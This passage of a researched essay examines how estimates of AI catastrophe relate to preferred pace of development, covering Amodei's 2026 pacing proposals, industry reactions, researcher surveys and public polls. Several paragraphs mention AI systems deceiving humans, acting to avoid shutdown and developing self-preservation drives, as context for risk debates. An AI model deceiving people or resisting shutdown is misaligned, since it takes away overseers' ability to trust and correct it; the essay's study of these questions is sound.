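2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

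Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. On the third, Amodei insisted that any agreement with China be either fully verifiable or so limited that cheating wouldn't give China military dominance. This condition partly answers the objection he made in January. It also means the slowdown he wants is fairly small unless verification becomes much better.

The change in Amodei's position is hard to explain by p(doom) alone. He had already put the chance of things going very badly at 25% a year earlier, when he wasn't calling for a slowdown. In 2026 he came to believe that safety work was falling behind and that extra time would now be useful.

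Amodei thinks a company can pursue the benefits and reduce the risk at once through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice that attracts good job candidates. In the second part of the essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

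Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but doubts that it justifies building AI at the frontier. Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. If even the best practices are woefully inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, then getting everyone to adopt them is not worth hurrying everyone. Amodei's argument requires the risks to be small enough for careful engineering and moderate caution to handle.

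### The dispute of September 2026

Within days of the September essay, prominent people in technology and government had taken sides. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects many of their statements. The table lists the main reasons people gave for supporting or opposing a coordinated slowdown.

| Person | Position | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | for | safety is worth the cost, whatever the competitive pressure |
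| Elon Musk, xAI | for | long-standing fear of AI |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | for | a critical moment that calls for common standards |
| President Donald Trump | against | low risk, competition with China, distrust of AI executives |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | against | market incentives |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | against | market incentives and legal liability |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | against | trust in self-regulation, distrust of Anthropic |

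Supporters of pacing disagreed about who should enforce it. Altman's company wanted mandatory national safety requirements. Hassabis had proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, that would test models for risks to national security. Musk doubted that government officials understood the technology well enough to judge new models, and suggested that competitors spend a week or two reviewing each other's models. Altman acknowledged most openly that safety measures have "significant costs" and would make progress slower than it could be. Barnett makes the same point, but Altman thought the measures were well worth it.

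Of the four opponents, only Trump based his position mainly on the risk being low. In posts on September 14, he called the risk a hoax (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

Trump gave other reasons too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that two days after the essay appeared, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. He also asked why the heads of AI companies would want regulation, implying that they had something to gain from it. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he and his allies considered the warnings either overblown or self-serving. Trump could have made the argument about competition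 even if he had believed the danger was real.

Huang argued that "market forces are already there" and that no new laws were necessary, since companies should hold products back until they are confident that customers will like them. Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory has both the incentive and the ability to move at a safe pace, and pointed out that companies face significant liability for harm. Neither man argued that AI is harmless, but their reasoning about incentives only works if the risk of the worst outcomes is very low. A company can't pay damages beyond its means, and no one would be left to sue after human extinction. In the models of AI races discussed earlier, companies can also rush even when all of them would be better off slowing down.

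In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect a company from its competitors. At the same time, he was content to let AI companies police themselves. These views are consistent if he thinks companies are more dangerous when they help write the law than when they compete.

People outside the industry also opposed Amodei's plan because they distrusted the companies. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thought the call for pacing might be sincere but would also give the leading laboratories time to deal with problems that fast-improving models had created for them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he didn't think the industry should regulate itself.

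The programmer Armin Ronacher writes in *P(doom)* (2026) that he doesn't expect AI to cause an extinction, even if nobody slows down. He shares Amodei's observations and, to a large degree, his concerns, but felt "in strong opposition" to Amodei's essay. He objects that a few American companies would decide who can do what with a technology they trained on everyone's data. He would rather have powerful models released with open weights, so that anyone could download and run them. He thinks wide access would itself help pace AI development, partly because the big companies could no longer run their models on such distorted economics.

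Ronacher's proposal is sensible only if he is right about extinction. Nobody can recall an open model after millions of people have copied it, so someone with a p(doom) of 10% should worry that a mistaken release would be permanent. Two people could therefore agree about the power of AI companies and still disagree about policy because their estimates of the risk differ.

Some of the disagreement was also about the meaning of "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, takes it to mean choosing a speed and adjusting it as conditions change, but complains that nobody knows how it would work in practice. As a result, opponents accuse supporters of having goals they don't have, and supporters promise benefits that pacing might not bring.

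### What people had done by December

On September 29, two weeks after calling the risk a hoax, Trump hosted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House, where they signed a one-page accord on AI safety. They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026).

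Both sides could sign because the accord didn't settle their dispute. According to Basu, Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Under the accord, companies agreed to look after safety themselves, as Huang and Zuckerberg had wanted. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest move toward Amodei's third step.

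Anthropic let the evaluation group METR investigate, and METR reported in early November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The finding supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down, though it doesn't show how dangerous the acceleration is.

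On November 30, Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes its five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
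- Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- A model that reached a new level of capability without matching gains in safety couldn't go ahead.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every rule. He therefore agrees with Zuckerberg that liability is useful but disagrees that it is enough.

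Anthropic also took several steps without needing a law. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). More than 100 technical employees, including some of its most senior capability researchers, are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved. The company fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, many of which its models had found. Buterin wants to accelerate this sort of defensive work, but it depended on the general-purpose models that he worries about.

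The 14-day wait drew the most criticism. Amodei recommends that a law require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised his earlier comparison of the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 and that the only safe choice was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

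Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total a year to a year and a half, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei believes could greatly reduce the risk. These totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Lifland expects the 14-day rule to cause a delay of only two to four weeks.

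## What surveys show about estimates and preferred pace

Amodei, Barnett and Pinker can each explain how their estimate of the risk fits the pace they want, but the views of a few well-known people don't show how common each combination is. Finding that out requires asking many people about both the risk and the pace they want, then comparing each person's answers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has collected the largest set of answers from AI researchers.

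### What researchers wanted in 2023

In the fall of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six top AI venues in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and 675 answered.

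| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Slightly more people wanted faster progress (38.4%) than slower (34.7%), and only a fifth chose either extreme. Nobody could choose to stop.

Researchers were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so someone who wanted American companies to hurry only because Chinese companies were hurrying had no reason to answer "faster". The question is therefore a fairly good measure of whether people think the world would be better with slower AI development, but it doesn't reliably show which policies they would support in the actual race.

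The answers are also three years old, so "current speed" meant the speed of 2023. Researchers then expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's model solved one of those, Navier–Stokes, within three years. A researcher who was happy with the pace of 2023 could easily think today's is too fast.

Almost everyone in the survey also answered a question about risk. It asked them to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. About 58% of researchers gave it at least 5%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

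Most researchers who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance were still optimists on balance. Of everyone surveyed, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave the worst outcome at least 5%. That 48% amounts to a third of all the researchers and 57% of those who gave the worst outcome at least 5%. AI Impacts concluded that confident optimists and confident pessimists are both rare.

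### What separate totals can show

About 38% of researchers gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, and about 35% wanted slower progress. These totals would be the same whether the two groups were mostly the same people or entirely different people.

A correlation measures how closely two answers go together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). The correlation between wanting slower progress and giving the worst outcome at least a 10% chance would be 0.93 if everyone who wanted slower progress also gave that estimate, and −0.57 if none of them did. Grace and colleagues' main results report the two sets of answers separately, so the correlation could be anywhere between those values.

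If 57.8% of researchers gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance and only 34.7% wanted slower progress, then at least 23.1% did the first without wanting a slowdown. They make up at least 40% of those who gave 5% or more. The table applies the same arithmetic to other groups.

| Group | Share of researchers | What must be true of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the worst outcome at least 5% | 57.8% | at least 40% did not want slower progress |
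| Gave the worst outcome less than 5% | 42.2% | at least 63% did not want much faster progress |
| Thought good outcomes likelier than bad | 68.3% | at least 44% did not want faster progress |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 70% | at least half did not want slower progress, and at least 12% wanted faster progress |

These minimums assume that the people who answered each question were typical of everyone surveyed, which is reasonable because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. Chance could still have moved the pace figures by three or four points, enough to lower the 40% in the first row to about a third.

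The second row bears on the claim that accelerationism is the logical stance for anyone who sees negligible risk. "Much faster" was the closest available answer to "as fast as possible", and at most 37% of the researchers with low estimates can have chosen it. Some of the others may have thought the risk was worth slowing down for, since an estimate of 4% isn't negligible. But if nearly all the researchers with low estimates wanted AI developed as fast as possible, far more of them should have chosen "much faster".

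In its weaker sense, accelerationism means only that nobody should deliberately slow AI down. About 65% of researchers preferred the current speed or a faster one. That share is more than large enough to include every researcher who gave the worst outcome less than a 5% chance, so it is possible, given these totals, that all of them would have opposed a slowdown.

Readers could probably calculate the correlation between risk estimates and preferred pace from the anonymized responses that AI Impacts has published. Nearly all of the 675 people who answered the question about pace must also have given a probability for the worst outcome, and a sample of that size is large enough to estimate the correlation to within about 0.08.

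### Who answered, and what they were answering

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took the survey. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum user called lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently. If the people who didn't respond were half as likely as respondents to give the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, the share of all contacted researchers who did so would be about 22%, rather than the 38% found among respondents.

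Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal. Surveys sent to more than 20,000 people usually get around 10%, and a well-known survey of life scientists got 15.7%. AI Impacts therefore did about as well as could be expected, but lilly's objection would apply to the other surveys too.

Missing responses can also distort the measured link between risk estimates and preferred pace. Suppose researchers who see little danger and want no slowdown are the most likely to ignore a survey about the future of AI. Because these researchers combine a low estimate with a preference for speed, leaving them out would make the two opinions look less connected than they are.

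Other critics objected to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answered that everyone who completed the survey had considered outcomes like extinction in two ways, and that four wordings all produced a median of 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one wording, but weaker evidence against the critics, since all four wordings mention human extinction.

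The answers also contain an inconsistency. Here are the three questions that dealt most directly with extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

| Cause or period | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

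Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, because the second includes the first. Yet researchers asked only about loss of control gave a higher median estimate than those asked about every cause. Different researchers answered each question, so none contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have affected the estimates about as much as anything the researchers knew.

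The researchers' forecasts of automation also depended on how the question was framed. They gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all tasks better than people by 2047, but the same chance for all occupations only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Ezra Karger and others that found a much larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower under some wordings than others, and much lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. A millionfold drop would turn 5% into 0.000005%. By Riggs's test, the first figure could justify up to six or seven years of delay and the second only a few minutes.

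AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most graduates, so their answers are probably steadier. Their average answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both 2022 and 2023 barely changed, although the mean probability for the worst of the five outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. But individual answers can be noisy even when the average is stable, and noise makes correlations look weaker. If half of the variation in stated estimates were noise, a true correlation of 0.7 between estimated risk and preferred pace would appear as about 0.5.

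Who is surveyed can affect estimates even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from the first of AI Impacts' three. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers'. People who attend a discussion of AI extinction are presumably more worried about it than most, and AI had also progressed for more than two years since the researchers answered.

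The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have raised the estimates of people who expect governments to step in before a disaster.

### Newer surveys of researchers

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 and released the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Scott Alexander quotes two of its results in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Over half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted society to give safety research more priority. In 2023, between 41% and 51% had given at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, depending on the wording, and 70% had wanted safety research to get more priority, so opinion had moved only slightly.

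Alexander uses these results against the theory that AI companies invented the risk to sell their products, because most of the researchers were academics with no company affiliation. The results are good evidence against that theory but weaker evidence about preferred pace, since a researcher who wants more money for safety work may be happy with the speed of development. As the table above shows, at least half of those who wanted more safety research in 2023 did not want slower progress.

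By November 2026, more researchers seemed to favor a slowdown than in 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In 2023, 34.7% had preferred slower progress.

The rise may be real, since AI has been advancing much faster and the heads of the leading companies argued publicly about it in September. But "frontier development" is narrower than "global AI progress". A researcher could want companies to stop building more powerful models while hospitals and factories adopt the existing ones as fast as they can. That researcher might have told AI Impacts that they wanted faster progress and still belong to Sandle's majority.

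### What the public wants

In the 2023 survey, 55% of the AI researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The public now favors slowing AI development more than the researchers did then. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, by Fox News, CBS News, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC and *The Economist*.

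| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast, or should slow or stop | Democrats | Republicans | Too slow, or should speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 64% | 54% | 6% |
| CBS News | mid-September | 55% | 68% | 41% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac | late September | 77% | – | – | 5% |
| AP-NORC | late September | 64% | 76% | 54% | 8% |
| *The Economist* | early October | 71% | 82% | 59% | 1% |

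Much of the difference between the polls probably comes from how the questions were worded. CBS News asked what US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, and 12% of people said they should stop it. A week later, Quinnipiac offered the option of stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", and 30% chose that. Someone confident that AI is safe could choose Quinnipiac's option, expecting a quick evaluation and a good result. Quinnipiac's poll therefore measures support for safety testing at least as much as support for a pause.

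Very few Americans want to speed up AI development, whichever survey question they are asked. Many more are content with the current pace. In the CBS News poll, 37% were content with it, and 44% didn't want a slowdown when those who wanted faster development are included.

In an October 2025 Yahoo News survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). About 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Most people who had used chatbots nevertheless found them helpful.

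If those 53% meant their answer literally, their views on how to respond are surprising. Even if everyone who wanted to stop AI development in the CBS News poll came from this group, more than three-quarters of the group would not want to stop it. The comparison is rough because the polls took place eleven months apart and reached different people. But by Riggs's test, someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not should accept many years of delay for even a modest improvement in the odds. Many of the 53% probably took "somewhat likely" to mean only that extinction could happen, not that its probability is above 50%.

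The other 47% in the Yahoo survey thought that AI was unlikely to destroy humanity or weren't sure. Only 7% of the CBS News sample wanted to speed AI up so, by the same comparison, at most about 15% of this group can have wanted that. As with the researchers, the strong form of accelerationism is uncommon even among people who see little danger, but the weak form could be very common.

In September 2026, CBS News asked the same people about harm from AI and the pace of its development. *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they would rather slow development than stop it. But these two majorities may not be made up of the same people. Suppose that 60% were worried. Since 55% wanted to slow or stop development, anywhere from none to all of the unworried people could have wanted that too.

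In a survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, majorities thought the benefits of expert-level and superhuman AI were good reasons to develop it, and majorities also thought the risks were good reasons not to. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. These answers don't give a p(doom), because they leave out how likely proper safeguards are.

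The institute also found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to count the risks as good reasons against developing it. But its test of knowledge included whether people knew that AI can deceive humans and can act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who scored well on those questions had already heard some of the most alarming facts about AI, which would help explain their greater concern. The finding is therefore a weaker reply than it may seem to researchers who blame public concern on misunderstanding.

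### How strong the link could be

Field's survey of 111 experts is the most direct evidence here that the two opinions go together, since the same people answered both questions. Those who thought that catastrophic risks were overstated tended to want AGI sooner. Almost everyone in the debate expects a link in that direction, but its strength is much harder to estimate from so few people. For example, if a sample of this size produced a correlation of 0.4, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.55. Thinking that other people overstate a risk is also not quite the same as giving it a low probability.

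The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for. For comparison, Democrats in the CBS News poll were 27 points more likely than Republicans to want AI slowed or stopped, a gap most people would call wide. With equal numbers in each party, that gap amounts to a correlation of about 0.27, so party accounts for only about 7% of the variation in partisans' answers.

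Party affiliation could also explain some of the correlation between people's risk estimates and the pace of development they prefer. If Democrats are both more worried about AI and more willing to regulate companies in general, worry about AI will correlate with support for slowing it down, even among people who didn't base one opinion on the other. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to compare worried and unworried people within the same party.

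The 2023 survey totals for AI researchers limit how much a researcher's risk estimate can explain about their preferred pace. If everyone who wanted slower progress had given the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, the correlation between giving at least 5% and wanting a slowdown would be 0.62, the highest the totals allow. Even then, 61% of the variation in who wanted a slowdown would remain unexplained. Dividing the researchers at 10% instead raises the limit to 0.93, but only if nearly everyone above 10% wanted slower progress and nobody below 10% did. That is hard to believe of a group in which so many people expect both very good and very bad outcomes.

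A correlation of around 0.4 between p(doom) and preferred pace would be respectable for a survey of opinions, but it would leave 84% of the variation unexplained. If people were split into a more worried half and a less worried half, and then into halves that prefer a slower or a faster pace, 70% of the more worried people would be in the slower half. Guessing someone's preferred pace from their p(doom) would be wrong 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

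## What moves the estimates, and whether attitudes come first

If a survey measures people's p(doom) and their support for rapid AI development only once, a correlation between the two doesn't show which came first. Most people who want AI soon would say that they looked at the risk, found it small, and saw no reason to wait. But people who already like AI or dislike regulation may find a low p(doom) easier to believe. A job, a political party or a circle of friends could also shape both opinions.

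Some people clearly changed their estimate of the risk before their attitude to AI development, such as Yudkowsky, who abandoned accelerationism, and Hinton, who left his job at Google. Neither change was convenient, so it's hard to attribute them to attitudes the two men already held. But both think about AI for a living and may not be typical.

### What the least worried experts know

For the 2025 expert survey, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% responded, or 111 people. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship program that Field also attended. Those percentages fit a group of 86 better than one of 111, presumably because some people quit before the question about their job. If so, the survey had only seven or eight safety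 researchers.

Field found two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. The other camp sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

The camps overlap more than these descriptions suggest. About 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is sensible if they think the danger is real but exaggerated.

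Many of the experts knew little about the arguments for worrying. One of the main ones is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being shut down, because these help with almost any goal. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% had heard of it. But in the detailed results, 21% knew it at least fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, so the share who had heard of it was well above 21%.

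Experts who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts familiar with it, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Some of that gap comes from the safety researchers, who nearly all disagreed. If they were all in the familiar group, leaving them out would raise the 15% to between 20% and 25%.

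Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But attitudes could just as plausibly come first. Someone who considers AI a harmless tool has little reason to read about instrumental convergence, and someone who is frightened of AI may choose a career studying it. Field also found that the most worried experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so the same reasoning would attribute their worry to not understanding how AI works.

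The survey included an experiment in which Field randomly gave each expert one of four texts: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. The experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign of firmly held worldviews. However, only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

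### How far an argument moves people

A much longer argument had a clearer effect at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator, then spent about 35 minutes drawing out his arguments and raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

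About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Their mean estimate of existential risk rose six points, to 57%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
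|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers raised their estimates of existential risk. Experts' estimates shifted down, but that shift comes from just two people. Experts had probably heard the arguments before and already accounted for them in their estimates.

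Before the event, people who knew more about the topic gave about the same estimates as everyone else. Afterward, they gave lower estimates than the others, the opposite of the pattern in Field's survey. One likely reason is that people who know little about AI risk and don't worry about it rarely attend talks on extinction, but some of them answered Field's email.

The Harvard results are weak evidence about people in general. The audience chose to come, and there was no control group to show how much people's answers would have changed after an hour on another subject. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask how fast people wanted AI developed, so the results don't show whether those who became more worried also became more supportive of a slowdown.

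A rougher poll did include a control. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace describes asking Americans for their p(doom), showing them one of eleven arguments, and asking again. One of the eleven was the control, a dummy argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. In the main round of 500 people, the real arguments raised p(doom) by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. By Riggs's test, an extra 1.3 points could justify up to 21 more months of delay, but the increase is small compared with the average starting estimate of 24%.

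The answers were also very noisy. People rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven. One person rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their p(doom) from 26% to zero. In an earlier round with counterarguments printed below each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. With estimates this unstable, a person's general feeling about AI could easily influence the number they give.

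### When people like a technology first

Psychologists call that influence the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people consult their overall feeling about something instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. If they like a technology, they judge its risks to be low and its benefits high, and if they dislike it, they do the opposite. In reality, riskier technologies should, if anything, be more beneficial, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

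*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. The average student's correlation between risk and benefit was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was in the predicted direction but only borderline statistically significant.

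The second experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. Finucane and colleagues gave 213 students in Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text didn't mention any.

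Individual students' ratings were less consistent than the averages. The texts changed the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and in the opposite direction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They confirmed the main result, except that reading about a technology's low benefits didn't make people think it was riskier. They also point out that the original experiment doesn't prove that feelings are responsible. People might instead reason that a safe technology is probably well designed, and so probably useful.

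If the affect heuristic applies to p(doom), people may count AI's benefits twice. Suppose someone with a p(doom) of 2% reads about the diseases AI could cure, learns nothing about its dangers, and lowers their estimate to 1%. By Riggs's test, the longest delay they could accept falls from 32 months to 16. But the test already counts the lives AI would save as a reason against delay, so the cures should not also lower the estimate.

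Surveys about AI show the pattern the heuristic predicts. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across many AI topics was −0.52. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports an inverse relationship among both experts and the public, and suggests that people adjust the two judgments to avoid mixed feelings. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), 68% of people who strongly agreed that AI would make life easier saw it as an opportunity, and 15% saw it as a risk.

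None of these surveys shows that people's feelings about AI came before their estimates of its risks and benefits. Someone who thinks alignment is easy has good reason to expect both low risk and large benefits, whatever they feel about AI. The risk ratings also aren't probabilities of catastrophe. In the 2024 study of AI topics, people's ratings of how likely a development was had no clear relationship to their ratings of how risky it was.

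### Money and employers

Each side of the debate accuses the other of having a financial motive. Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that extinction warnings advertise how powerful AI is. Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), adding that the warnings distract from the damage AI is already doing. A third version is David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture against Anthropic.

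Alexander replied to all three in October 2026. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb. On the first point, he noted that Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

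His best evidence is a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence, though he didn't work in the technology industry then. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race between AI developers. Anthropic didn't exist in either year, so it can't have been the reason for his fear.

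This answers the claim that the companies invented the risk, but money can influence people in less obvious ways. A founder who sincerely fears AI might still settle on an estimate low enough to let him keep building it. A company might also publicize the employee warnings that are useful to it and discourage the rest. Field's survey offers a little evidence against the sales-pitch theory, since people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated. But it probably included only 14 people from industry, so the difference could be due to chance.

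In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) makes the opposite accusation. Johnston collected over 10,000 tweets from September 2026 and found that attacks on AI safety advocates jumped after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Many came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Others came from commentators with no known ties to the industry.

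Johnston's evidence shows who spread the message, but not whether they believe it or why. Johnston also searched only for tweets that attacked AI safety, so the results can't show how many people with low estimates have a financial interest in them. Marc Andreessen's firm would profit from light regulation, but he may have invested in AI because he already thought it was safe.

### Party, temperament and friends

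Political loyalty more plausibly shapes both opinions, because few people choose a party for its views on AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, down nine points since 2023. Among Democrats, the figure rose from 46% to 51%. Trump's return to the White House in between might explain why the parties moved in opposite directions, which is hard to explain by AI itself. Similarly, Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation was one point better among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points better in 2026.

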